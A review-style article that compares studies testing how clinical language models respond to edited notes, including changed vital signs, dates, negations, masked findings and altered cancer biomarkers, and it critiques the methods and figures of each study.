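The expected answer depends on the task. A model asked what dose the note records should answer "50 mg". A model asked to review the woman's medication should point out that 50 mg of warfarin is probably a mistake. It should not silently correct the dose to 5 mg, since the doctor may have meant a different dose. For drugs with a very wide range of usual doses, a tenfold error may look normal, and the model can catch it only if the note includes the reason for the prescription or an earlier dose.

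Other errors are so obvious that it is best to infer the intended value. If a note gives a temperature of "98.6 °C", any clinician will assume the writer meant Fahrenheit, just as Kreuzthaler's emergency doctor would understand "90/455". It is sensible for a model to keep its diagnosis after this edit, though mentioning the error would also help. In NumPert, many models treated the minus sign in an edited percentage as a typing error, and this counted against them, but the same reading would be correct for a heart rate of "-80".

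None of the clinical studies described below tested doses. Their edits cover vital signs, dates, ages and other personal details.

### The same readings in three formats

*How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* (Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues, 2026) tests how much format matters when the values stay the same. The study took the vital signs of 200 patients from MIMIC-IV, with 1 to 50 sets of readings per patient, and presented each patient's readings in three formats. The first was a list of labelled fields, as in a database, and the second was a fixed sentence with the numbers filled in. The third imitated real notes. To produce it, GPT-4.1-mini located the vital signs in notes from public collections, and a program replaced those numbers with the MIMIC-IV patients' readings.

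The ClinicNumRobBench benchmark tests four operations. Retrieval questions ask for one reading at a given time. Arithmetic questions ask for a calculation, such as mean arterial pressure. Comparison questions ask when a reading was highest or lowest, or when it first crossed a threshold. Aggregation questions ask how many readings meet a condition. The stated total is 1,624 questions, but the counts for the four operations add up to 1,424.

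The next table gives average accuracy over 17 sets of results, calculated from the individual scores, with GPT-5 shown separately. (Qwen3-8B counts twice, once with its reasoning mode on.)

| Operation | All: database fields | All: fixed sentence | All: note style | GPT-5: database fields | GPT-5: note style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 96.6% | 95.8% | 88.2% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Arithmetic | 76.0% | 77.7% | 70.1% | 97.3% | 93.5% |
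| Comparison | 54.9% | 57.8% | 44.4% | 86.7% | 72.2% |
| Aggregation | 48.7% | 50.8% | 39.1% | 78.6% | 62.2% |

Finding a number is much easier for these models than comparing or counting several. With database fields, GPT-4.1-mini outscored GPT-5, the most recent model, on both comparison (95.3%) and aggregation (82.6%). Most of the models had particular trouble finding the first time a reading fell below a threshold.

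Turning the fields into sentences did not lower accuracy on average, except for a small loss in retrieval. Imitating real notes lowered accuracy on all four operations. To find out why, Nguyen and colleagues changed one feature of the fixed sentence at a time and repeated the aggregation questions. Abbreviations such as "HR" and missing units caused most of the errors, especially in combination, while the order of the readings and the punctuation had little effect. This is plausible, since "120" could be a heart rate or a blood pressure, and the reader needs the label or unit to tell which.

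Longer texts and errors in replacing the numbers may also account for part of the drop. The note-style texts averaged 1,480 tokens, against 551 for the fixed sentences. A manual check of the number replacement in 100 texts found 96 correct. If each of those texts was a single set of readings, ten sets in a row would all be correct only about two-thirds of the time ($0.96^{10} \approx 0.66$). Not every error would affect the answer, but the losses in comparison and aggregation, which can need many sets, are probably somewhat overstated. In retrieval, which needs only one reading, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1-mini lost less than four points, which these errors could explain.

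Nguyen and colleagues also compared six medical models with the general models they were built from. The table shows accuracy with database fields, first for each medical model and then for its base model.

| Medical model and its base | Arithmetic | Comparison | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MediPhi, from Phi-3.5-mini | 22.0% / 75.8% | 29.5% / 53.3% | 15.9% / 55.2% |
| MedGemma-4B, from Gemma-3-4B | 71.3% / 79.2% | 1.6% / 63.5% | 15.9% / 41.8% |
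| Meditron3-Qwen2.5, from Qwen2.5-7B | 83.3% / 89.2% | 36.3% / 67.4% | 50.3% / 60.2% |
| Meditron3-Llama, from Llama-3.1-8B | 43.3% / 60.8% | 2.4% / 18.4% | 15.4% / 15.9% |
| UltraMedical, from Llama-3.1-8B | 66.7% / 60.8% | 27.2% / 18.4% | 31.3% / 15.9% |
| Huatuo-o1, from Llama-3.1-8B | 59.8% / 60.8% | 49.6% / 18.4% | 35.3% / 15.9% |

The first four models did worse than their bases on all three operations. UltraMedical and Huatuo-o1, whose medical training included worked reasoning, did better on comparison and aggregation. Medical training itself may therefore matter less than whether it includes reasoning.

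Some of these gaps may have other causes. Phi-3.5-mini ran in its reasoning mode, which could explain part of its lead over MediPhi. MedGemma's 1.6% on comparison is suspicious because it got 71.3% of the calculations right. Comparison questions require a date and time in an exact format, so a model that found the right reading but gave its value instead would score nothing. These results may show that medical training made some models worse at following instructions, which is a separate fault.

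### Dates and ages

Changing a value can also leave the correct answer unchanged. *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (Hellemans, Stroobants and colleagues, September 2026) describes encoders that find names, dates, ages and other identifying details in Dutch clinical notes so that a hospital can hide them before sharing the notes. If a tester moves a date by several years, the encoder should still identify it as a date.

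The test used two encoders of the same design, one trained on 4,470 real hospital notes and the other on 6,493 artificial ones. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of dates or ages that each encoder found and labelled correctly after each edit. An asterisk marks a statistically significant loss.

| Edit | Test notes | Trained on hospital notes | Trained on artificial notes |
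|---|---|---|---|
| Date format | Hospital | -0.66 | +0.25 |
| Date format | Artificial | -0.46 | -0.50* |
| Date format | Primary care | +0.64 | -0.96* |
| Date value | Hospital | -4.83* | -4.02* |
| Date value | Artificial | -2.10* | -0.16 |
| Date value | Primary care | -7.77* | -4.06* |
| Age format | Hospital | -7.53 | -3.70 |
| Age format | Artificial | -1.51 | -0.57 |
| Age format | Primary care | -4.94 | -0.56 |

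Changing the date itself hurt performance more than reformatting it in five of the six comparisons. The encoder trained on hospital notes found fewer dates as the years moved further into the past, so it had apparently learned which years were likely as well as what a date looks like. Tests that only reformatted dates would have missed this. It matters in practice because a hospital's archive covers many years, and its new notes will contain years that were absent from the training notes.

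Some of the losses for age format are large, but they are uncertain. The hospital figure is based on only 27 ages in 19 notes, and none of the six losses was statistically significant.

### Changing one vital sign at a time

DeVisE tests edits to values that should often change the model's answer. In the second version of the paper, Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues took 1,001 intensive care patients from MIMIC-IV and kept only the parts of their notes that describe the time of admission. They then changed one vital sign or personal detail (age, gender or ethnicity) at a time, drawing five new values from each range of the severity scale. This produced 166,731 edits.

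Eight models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-OSS-120B and Llama-3.3-70B, predicted whether each patient would die in hospital and which of four bands their length of stay would fall in. Each patient had two texts, the full admission note and a short list containing only age, gender, ethnicity and vital signs.

The researchers first measured perplexity, which is how improbable a text is under a given model. Perplexity rose as the edits moved further from the patient's real condition, in either direction. The models that allowed this measurement therefore rated the new numbers as less likely, but this doesn't show that they used a number such as heart rate to judge a patient's risk.

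A prediction counted as moving in the right direction if the estimated risk or length of stay rose when the vital sign became more abnormal, or fell when it became less abnormal. A model whose estimates moved at random would be right about half the time.

| Average of eight models | Answers that flipped | Estimates that moved the right way |
|---|---|---|
| Death, full note | 4.4% | 67.1% |
| Death, short list | 21.9% | 87.9% |
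| Length of stay, full note | 3.4% | 65.2% |
| Length of stay, short list | 29.0% | 81.0% |

Changing answers more often did not mean better judgment. When predicting length of stay from full notes, GPT-4.1-mini changed its answer most often, after 11.3% of edits, but its estimates moved in the right direction only 56.2% of the time, the lowest of the eight figures. Llama-3.3-70B's estimated risk of death shifted a lot even when the new value was no more or less severe than the old one. Edits within one range should reveal such shifts.

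The models were also poor at predicting length of stay. Their accuracy averaged 29% on full notes and 26% on the short lists, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four equally common bands. A model can therefore respond in the right direction to a change in heart rate while predicting length of stay little better than chance.

Some of the expected directions are debatable. The scale treats very low and very high values as equally severe, which Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues acknowledge may not match their real effects. It also classes a systolic pressure of 120 to 139 as high, and the average in this group was 129. Lowering an intensive care patient's pressure from 129 to 100 therefore counts as an improvement, though a doctor might be more worried by the second reading. Because each edit changes only one number, a diastolic pressure of 130 could also appear next to a systolic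 pressure of 118, which is impossible because diastolic pressure is by definition the lower of the two.

### Do models neglect numbers?

A flip rate of 4.4% on full notes doesn't show that models make little use of numbers, because many of the edits should not have changed the answer. Some new values fell in the same range as the old ones, and others made little difference next to the rest of the note. For example, one patient in DeVisE had advanced lung cancer, a history of heart attack and stroke, and shortness of breath while receiving oxygen. Raising her heart rate from 94 to 120 should increase her estimated risk of death somewhat, but a doctor who already expected her to die, or to survive, might well not change their mind.

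A model's default answer can also hide its response to edits. Given full notes, Phi4-14B correctly predicted whether a patient would die in only 28% of cases, although just 7% of patients died. It must therefore have wrongly predicted death for survivors who made up at least 65% of all patients. Making those patients sicker couldn't flip the answer, because it was already "death". GPT-OSS-120B had the opposite problem with the short lists. Its accuracy was 93%, the same as always predicting survival, and its answers flipped after only 1.6% of edits.

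The short lists are strong evidence that models do not generally neglect numbers. When a model had little other information, its estimates usually moved in the right direction and its answers flipped several times as often. The near-perfect retrieval scores in ClinicNumRobBench also show that most models can find a number when asked to.

There is more support for the narrower claim that some models give numbers too little weight when a note contains a lot of other information. OpenBioLLM-70B is the clearest case. On full notes it was right about death for 82% of patients, which means it predicted survival for at least three-quarters of them, so many of its answers could have changed. For most vital signs, two of the five ranges are "very low" and "very high", so about 40% of the edits gave the patient a reading such as a heart rate below 41 or a temperature of 40 °C or more. Yet only 4.0%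 of its answers flipped, and its estimates moved the right way just 54.8% of the time, barely better than chance. On the short lists its estimates moved the right way 82.4% of the time, so the model could use the same numbers when they appeared without the other information.

Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues derived the expected direction of change from a scale but had no clinicians' estimates of its size, so it is unknown how much more the answers should have changed. Asking doctors to predict the outcome from the original and edited notes would provide those estimates.

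## Evaluations that apply several kinds of edit together

Testing one kind of edit at a time can't show whether a model handles a reversed symptom better than a missing one. A few studies have applied several kinds of edit to the same texts and tested the same models on the edited versions. Their findings shouldn't be read as a reliable ranking of the edits by harm, because the order differs between studies, and in one study the published figures don't match the formula that is supposed to produce them.

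### Sixteen edits and three encoders

The 2021 study by Moradi and colleagues is now mainly of historical interest. It tested ClinicalBERT, ClinicalXLNet and ClinicalELMo, three encoders trained on MIMIC notes, on four tasks. The tasks were finding the patients, treatments and outcomes described in trial abstracts, classifying relations between medical problems and treatments in patient reports, answering MedNLI questions, and rating the similarity of two sentences from Mayo Clinic records.

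These are ClinicalELMo's scores out of 100 when each text had at most one edit:

| Task | Original | Word deleted | Negation | Synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial details (F1) | 69.4 | 63.3 | 61.4 | 60.4 |
| Relations (F1) | 69.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 | 62.1 |
| MedNLI (accuracy) | 78.5 | 74.6 | 63.3 | 69.2 |
| Sentence similarity (correlation) | 77.4 | 69.1 | 65.1 | 66.0 |

Negation lowered scores the most on three of the four tasks, and deletion lowered them the least on all four. The other two encoders lost between 4 and 9 points after a deletion, much like ClinicalELMo. But the program deleted words at random, so it often removed something unimportant. In one example, it changed "acutely short of breath" to "short of breath".

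Negation tests different things in different tasks. In MedNLI, negating a sentence usually changes the right answer. In a trial abstract, "the drug did not reduce pain" names the same drug and outcome as "the drug reduced pain", so a model that extracts drugs and outcomes should extract the same words from both.

The original scores come from complete test sets, while the edited ones come from the 200 hand-checked samples for each edit. With 200 MedNLI questions, accuracy has a standard error of about three points. Chance could therefore explain the four-point fall after deletions, but it almost certainly doesn't explain the 15-point fall after negations.

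One of ClinicalBERT's errors shows why the hand-corrected answers matter. In a MedNLI pair, the first sentence reported mild aortic stenosis on an echocardiogram, and the second was edited to say that the echocardiogram did not show narrowing of the aorta. The right answer was "contradiction", but ClinicalBERT chose "neutral". It had answered the original pair correctly, presumably with "entailment", so a count of flipped answers would include this error as a successful response to the negation.

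Moradi and colleagues also asked ten people with medical degrees or in medical training to judge 50 edited texts. Twenty had been edited by deletion, negation, changes to word order or synonym substitution, the four edits most likely to alter meaning. By majority vote, 30% of these kept their meaning, 25% changed meaning, 40% were no longer understandable, and the vote was tied on the remaining 5%. The other 30 texts had typing errors, abbreviations and other edits less likely to alter meaning, and 87% of them kept their meaning.

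The figures for the riskier edits are hard to interpret because they pool all four kinds of edit, and keeping the original meaning is a success for a synonym edit but a failure for a negation. Still, eight of the twenty texts made no sense to the readers, so anyone who runs such edits without checking them will probably test models on many texts that make no sense.

Scores fell further as the number of edits grew. Depending on the encoder and the task, the average loss was 5.1 to 9.1 points with one word-level edit per text and 10.6 to 15.3 points with up to four. The amount of editing can therefore matter as much as the kind, so this study is hard to compare with those that change every finding in a note.

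### Edited statements about clinical trials

One 2024 task in SemEval, an annual series of competitions for language-processing systems, used NLI4CT, a set of statements about clinical trials. Systems had to classify each statement as supported or contradicted by part of a trial report. The organisers had edited some statements by rewording them, making them contradict the report, or changing their numbers.

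The competition reported two scores in addition to F1. Faithfulness measures how often a system changes its answer, as it should, when an edit changes the meaning. Consistency measures how often it keeps its answer when an edit preserves the meaning. Faithfulness corresponds to a directional test and consistency to an invariance test.

The overview paper, *SemEval-2024 Task 2* (2024), gives an average faithfulness of 0.72 and an average consistency of 0.67. Different teams had the best scores, 0.95 for faithfulness and 0.81 for consistency. Four of 25 participants reached 0.9 for faithfulness, but only one reached 0.8 for consistency. The systems were therefore better at changing their answers when an edit changed the meaning than at keeping them when it didn't.

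The same pattern appears in individual entries. Liu and Thoma (2024), in *FZI-WIM at SemEval-2024 Task 2*, describe a system with the highest F1 score in the competition (0.80). It ranked third for faithfulness (0.90) but twelfth for consistency (0.73). The system generated its reasoning several times and took a majority vote, which raised consistency by less than one percentage point over a single attempt. Micluța-Câmpeanu, Creangă and colleagues (2026), in *UniBuc at SemEval-2024 Task 2*, report a consistency of 0.72 for their 2024 entry, which used the language model SOLAR without further training. They found that the model tended to rely on simple shortcuts, especially when an edit preserved the meaning.

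Low consistency also makes the faithfulness scores less impressive. A consistency of 0.67 means that the average system changed its answer after about 33% of edits that should not have affected it. By the reasoning of Yang and colleagues, this 33% is the baseline for judging the 72% of answers that changed when they should have, so the change in meaning accounts for about 39 percentage points. This estimate is rough because the two sets of edits may have changed different amounts of text.

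Weak systems may show hardly any gap. Aguiar, Zweigenbaum and Naderi (2024), in *SEME at SemEval-2024 Task 2*, report a faithfulness of 0.64 and a consistency of 0.56 for their best system, based on Flan-T5-large. Guessing between two answers would score about 0.5 on both. Good scores on one measure also don't guarantee good scores on another. For example, one team reached a faithfulness of 0.9 with an F1 score of only 0.69.

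NLI4CT includes neither masked nor missing findings, and its texts are trial reports rather than patients' notes. The averages above also combine several kinds of edit, so they can't show whether models handled numeric changes worse than rewording.

### Generated notes and the latent flip rate

Vijayaraj applied all four edits to clinical notes in his July 2025 study. Most of the notes are artificial and describe simulated patients from DDXPlus, a dataset that presents symptoms and medical history as questions and answers. Each of these patients has one of seven diagnoses: pneumonia, pulmonary embolism, atrial fibrillation, tuberculosis, reflux disease, asthma or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Vijayaraj also used 90 real discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV.

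The procedure has six steps:

1. A language model writes a clinical note from each simulated patient's answers.
2. A program edits 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the eligible terms or numbers.
3. The language model under test reads the note and gives a diagnosis.
4. A separate encoder turns the note into a vector. ClinicalBERT does this for the generated notes, and Clinical-Longformer, which accepts longer texts, for the real ones.
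5. Principal component analysis (PCA) shortens the vector. It finds the directions in which the unedited notes differ most and keeps enough of them to cover 90% of the variation, usually 30 to 40.
6. A simple classifier, trained on the unedited notes and their true diagnoses, predicts a diagnosis from the shortened vector.

The models under test were GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and MedGemma-27B, all from 2023 to 2025.

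Let $d_0^{(i)}$ be the classifier's diagnosis for the original version of note $i$, and $d_t^{(i)}$ its diagnosis after an edit at intensity $t$. The latent diagnosis flip rate (LDFR) for $N$ notes is:

$$\text{LDFR}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[d_0^{(i)} \ne d_t^{(i)}\right]$$

It is an ordinary flip rate, except that the answers come from the classifier and not from the language model. The idea is to detect edits that push a note's vector across the boundary between two diagnoses, even if the two versions of the text look similar. The paper gives these values under the heading "LDFR":

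| Edit | Notes | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | Generated | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Negation | Generated | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Synonyms | Generated | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Numbers | Generated | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Masking | Real | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Negation | Real | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
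| Synonyms | Real | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Numbers | Real | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

Vijayaraj concludes that masking is the most disruptive edit and that models make too little use of numbers.

### Why the table can't show a flip rate

At 0% intensity the note is unchanged, so the classifier gives the same diagnosis twice and the flip rate must be zero. But the table lists 0.91 for the generated notes and about 0.69 for the real ones, and the values mostly fall as the edits increase, whereas a flip rate would normally rise.

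The figures make sense if they measure agreement between the classifier and the language model. The paper's conclusion supports this reading, since it interprets the fall from 91% to 55% as the classifier no longer following the language model's diagnosis. Elsewhere, though, the paper treats high values as a sign of fragility, as the formula requires. It therefore uses the same name for two quantities, one that falls as fragility increases and one that rises.

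The results for the generated notes probably leave out one of the five models. Every value for those notes corresponds to a whole number of cases out of 400, which fits four models and 100 notes, while every value for the real notes corresponds to a whole number out of 455, which fits five models and 91 notes, one more note than the paper reports.

Agreement between the language model and the classifier can fall even when the language model's diagnosis stays the same. Suppose both diagnose pneumonia from the original note. If only the classifier changes its diagnosis to asthma after the edit, agreement falls. If both change to asthma, agreement stays perfect even though both diagnoses have changed.

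The classifier may well be the less stable of the two. It learned from complete notes, which look very different from notes full of "[MASK]". It also had only 100 notes across seven diagnoses, about 14 for each, and a classifier with 30 to 40 inputs can fit so few notes closely without learning much that applies to new ones. Vijayaraj used cross-validation to check for this but doesn't report the results.

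ClinicalBERT computes the vectors from the text of each note, so they can't show how the models under test represent that note internally, although one of the paper's figures describes them as GPT-4o-mini's latent space. ClinicalBERT accepts at most 512 tokens, and the notes that GPT-4o-mini and Llama wrote average 533 and 555. If those lengths were counted in tokens similar to ClinicalBERT's, the encoder never received the end of many notes. Vijayaraj acknowledges that a fixed encoder may not match the models' own representations.

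The paper's accuracy figures do not depend on the encoder, but they compare the model's answer with the original diagnosis. A model is therefore marked wrong if it rightly drops pneumonia after the program negates every pneumonia symptom. No clinician judged whether the diagnosis should have changed, which Vijayaraj lists as a limitation.

When Gourabathina and colleagues altered only a patient's gender or tone, the physicians' majority verdict changed in roughly 9% to 27% of cases, depending on the edit. Some of those changes occurred because different physicians read the two versions. Negating every finding in a note should change the verdict far more often than these mild edits did.

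*MedEinst* (2026) shows how to build a clearer test from the same DDXPlus patients. In one pair of cases, the symptoms and family history are identical, and the only difference is that the patient has a history of spontaneous pneumothorax in the first and deep vein thrombosis in the second. A previous clot in a leg vein makes a clot in the lung more likely, so the tester can predict how the diagnosis should change.

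The flat line for numeric edits has a simpler explanation, which is that the generated notes may contain few numbers. Two clinicians reviewed five of these notes and pointed out that vital signs were missing. The reflux note printed in the appendix has "Not provided in the data" for vital signs, and its only numbers are the patient's age and the four weeks in which she hadn't travelled. If the other notes are similar, the program had almost nothing to edit, and the flat line isn't evidence of how models use numbers. The real notes probably contain more measurements, but shifting those by 5% to 15% often shouldn't change a diagnosis.

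Whether masking or negation reduces agreement more also depends on the notes. At 25% intensity, masking lowered agreement to 0.55 on the generated notes, while negation lowered it only to 0.85. On the real notes, negation lowered it to 0.40 and masking to 0.52. Raising the intensity of negation on the real notes above 25% made almost no further difference. It is unclear why, and the paper doesn't show any of the negated notes.

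### Changing the facts in cancer charts

Turk (2026), in *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents*, states in advance how each edit should change a model's advice, so that there is an expected answer to compare it with. The study uses 224 cases prepared for tumour boards, meetings at which specialists agree on a patient's cancer treatment. The typical chart has about 80,000 characters.

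One edit changes "HER2-positive" to "HER2-negative". HER2 is a protein that some tumours produce in excess, and drugs such as trastuzumab target it. After the edit, the model should stop recommending those drugs. A second language model compares the advice before and after the edit. It awards 1 point if the model drops all the HER2 drugs, half a point if it drops only some or hedges, and nothing if the advice is unchanged.

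The twelve edits fall into five groups. Reversing a biomarker is a negation, and removing every mention of it is an omission. Others add a treatment that has already failed, or add or remove an operation. Only five cases had a change of cancer stage, too few to be useful. The average scores for the other groups were:

| Edit | Cases | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | Grok 4.20 |
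|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomarker reversed | 129 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Failed treatment added | 269 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Biomarker removed | 80 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Surgery added or removed | 306 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Although these models are much newer than those in the earlier studies, five of the six still did worse when a biomarker was removed than when it was changed from positive to negative. That is plausible, because a reversed result gives the model definite information and a deletion does not. But the scores for removed biomarkers are unreliable. On a sample of 100 answers, three medical professionals and the judging model agreed well about reversed biomarkers, with a kappa of 0.67 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but barely better than chance about removed ones, with a kappa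 of 0.07.

The reviewers' comments suggest that many of the edits were at fault in the surgery results, which Turk describes as a safety blind spot in every model. They found 29 of the 49 surgery cases in the sample medically incoherent. Often the program had added an operation meant to cure the cancer to the chart of a patient whose cancer had already spread, and a model that sensibly ignored the operation scored zero.

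Scores were no better on the 20 surgery cases that nobody flagged, averaging about 0.10 from both the reviewers and the judging model. That is a small sample, and coherent edits can still be incomplete. The program removes an operation by deleting its entry in the list of procedures, but a later entry may still describe the patient as "post-op". Biomarker edits can also miss mentions, because a search for "HER2-positive" or "HER2+" won't find "HER2 3+", a common way to report a positive result. If a contradictory mention survives, keeping the original advice may be reasonable.

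Under the rule for removed operations, a model's explanation should also mention that the surgery is "no longer documented", but a model given only the edited chart can't determine that it was ever documented. The rule gives full marks for changing the timing of treatment, although asking about the surgery would also be a sensible response.

In a further experiment on 100 surgery edits, the models looked up sections of the chart themselves instead of receiving it whole. Sonnet's score rose from 0.07 to 0.27 and GPT-5's from 0.07 to 0.24, while GPT-5.4 stayed at 0.05, although it looked up mostly the same sections. This may show that some models use a fact better when they retrieve it themselves. But each section was cut off at 8 kilobytes, which may have removed some of the contradictory mentions.

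Turk also scored each model by how well its advice on the original charts matched the specialists' recommendations. GPT-5 ranked first and Grok last, whereas Grok ranked first on the edits. With only six models, this disagreement could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36), but it does show that a model that gives good advice on an unedited chart may not do so on an edited one.

### Editing notes to test the scorer

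Edits can also test tools that grade clinical notes. In *From Feedback to Checklists*, Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues (2025) used clinicians' comments on AI-drafted notes to write a checklist of 25 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the plan records all relevant doses. A language model answers the questions for each note. To test whether the checklist could detect bad notes, the researchers damaged up to 207 reference notes in eleven ways, including deleting sentences or whole sections, shuffling sentences and inserting false information.

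The average score fell by 2.30 with this 25-question checklist and by 0.91 with a simpler one of ten questions. Zhou and colleagues conclude that their checklist detects damage better. But they define the score as the proportion of questions a note passes, which can't fall by more than 1, so the figures must be in some other unit. If the unit is questions, the score fell by about 9% of the total on both checklists. If it is percentage points, both scores barely changed. The longer checklist did detect some damage that the shorter one missed, such as repeated sentences.

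One of the eleven edits was a paraphrase by Gemini 1.5 Pro. The checklist's score fell significantly after every edit, including the paraphrase, and the researchers counted this as a success. But if the paraphrases preserved the meaning, they should have scored the same as the originals. None of the edits was meant to leave the score unchanged, so the test can't show whether the checklist detects damage or penalizes any departure from the reference note.

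### Does training on one edit protect against another?

If training on negations also made a model better at handling missing findings, developers could prepare it for all four edits by training it on one or two. The most detailed evidence on whether training carries over in this way comes from fact-checking. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) trained small Qwen3 models on the six number edits from their earlier study. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B recognised that an edit had made a true claim false.

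| Edit | No extra training | Trained on the other five edits | Trained on this edit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to a wrong number | 85.1% | 97.8% | 96.4% |
| Wrong range | 82.4% | 95.3% | 97.4% |
| Random replacement | 87.0% | 94.0% | 97.7% |
| Wrong number in words | 69.6% | 62.0% | 97.2% |
| Minus sign added | 27.3% | 67.3% | 98.1% |
| Masking with "#" | 8.9% | 13.4% | 100% |

Rounding, ranges and random replacement all leave a visible wrong number, and training on one of them protected the model well against the others. It gave hardly any protection against masking, and training on masking alone did little to protect against the other edits. The model could answer only "true" or "false", so it learned to call a claim false when it contained "####". Applied to a clinical note, the same rule would treat a missing result as a negative one.

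Ordinary training on unedited claims made the model much worse. It recognised only 8.7% of the falsified claims afterwards, compared with 62.8% before, apparently because it had learned to confirm anything that resembled a true claim. (The figures for the untrained model exclude answers in the wrong format, so they may be a little too high.)

Training on one kind of edit can also make a model reject too many true claims. When the model was trained only on random replacements, the share of true claims it accepted after their number was replaced with a correct range fell from 85.3% to 18.4%. A study that tested only meaning-changing edits would not have detected this drop.

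Even training on all six edits had limits. Aarnes and Setty tested the model on pairs of Wikipedia sentences in which the number in the evidence changed but the claim did not. The trained model judged both versions correctly in 54.5% of pairs, compared with 84.3% for the untrained one. It accepted "\$24.9 million" as support for "grossed more than \$25 million" because it had learned to check whether two numbers were close. A clinical model with the same habit might accept a heart rate of 119 as evidence that the rate was above 120. A model trained on both kinds of example scored above 97% on each.

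Medical evidence on transfer is more limited. In Ming and colleagues' study of article labels, training the encoder on masked terms only modestly protected it against concept substitution combined with random word changes.

Balogh (2026), in *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders*, used sparse autoencoders to study the internal states of GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5. A sparse autoencoder rewrites such a state as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, which researchers hope are easier to interpret. Balogh trained autoencoders to respond more evenly to edits such as negations, synonyms and changed numbers. The autoencoders' weakest responses became stronger, even for kinds of edit not used in training.

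This is a form of transfer, and these vectors come from the language models themselves, unlike Vijayaraj's. But the models' weights stayed fixed, and a larger internal response doesn't show that a model would answer better. A larger response to synonyms isn't clearly desirable either, because a good representation should respond less to synonyms than to negations. Balogh leaves the effect on answers to separate tests.

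### The results side by side

| Study | Task | Edits | Expected answer | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moradi and colleagues | Extraction, inference, similarity | Sixteen, including deletion, negation and synonyms | Corrected by hand for risky edits | Three clinical encoders | ClinicalELMo on MedNLI: 78.5% before, 74.6% after deletion, 63.3% after negation, 69.2% after synonyms |
| *SemEval-2024 Task 2* | Checking statements about trials | Rewording, contradiction, numbers | Depends on whether the meaning changed | Competition entries from 2024 | Average faithfulness 0.72, consistency 0.67 |
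| Vijayaraj | Diagnosis | Masking, negation, synonyms, numbers | None set for edited notes | Five models from 2023 to 2025 | Agreement with a classifier on generated notes falls from 0.91 to 0.35, 0.71, 0.73 and 0.89 |
| Turk | Cancer treatment advice | Biomarkers, earlier treatment, surgery, stage | Stated beforehand, without independent clinical review | Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.33 to 0.52 for reversed biomarkers, 0.23 to 0.41 for removed ones |
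| Zhou and colleagues | Grading notes | Eleven, including deletion and paraphrase | Lower score after every edit | Two checklists scored by a language model | Average fall of 2.30 against 0.91, in unclear units |
| Aarnes and Setty | Fact-checking, not clinical | Six number edits | True or false | Qwen3, GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Training protects against some untrained edits but not masking |

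Removing information looks like the mildest edit in the first row and the harshest in the third. These results may not conflict, because Moradi and colleagues deleted one random word per text, while Vijayaraj masked up to every medical term in a note. A fair comparison would have to match the amount of text changed and the importance of the facts in it.

The scores also measure different things. In Vijayaraj's table, the 0.35 for masking is the share of cases in which two programs agreed, while the 0.32 for a removed biomarker in Turk's table is an average that includes half marks. Converting both to percentages or ranks would hide this difference. A model that kept its original diagnosis after a decisive negation would also look robust in Vijayaraj's accuracy figures but fail Turk's test.

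Even within one study, the ranking of models can depend on how many cases each kind of edit has. Grok leads Turk's overall table with 0.47, and GPT-5 comes fourth with 0.43. But nearly three-quarters of the cases involve a failed treatment or surgery, the two groups in which Grok did best. If the four groups in the table above counted equally, GPT-5 would come first and Grok second, with almost identical scores.
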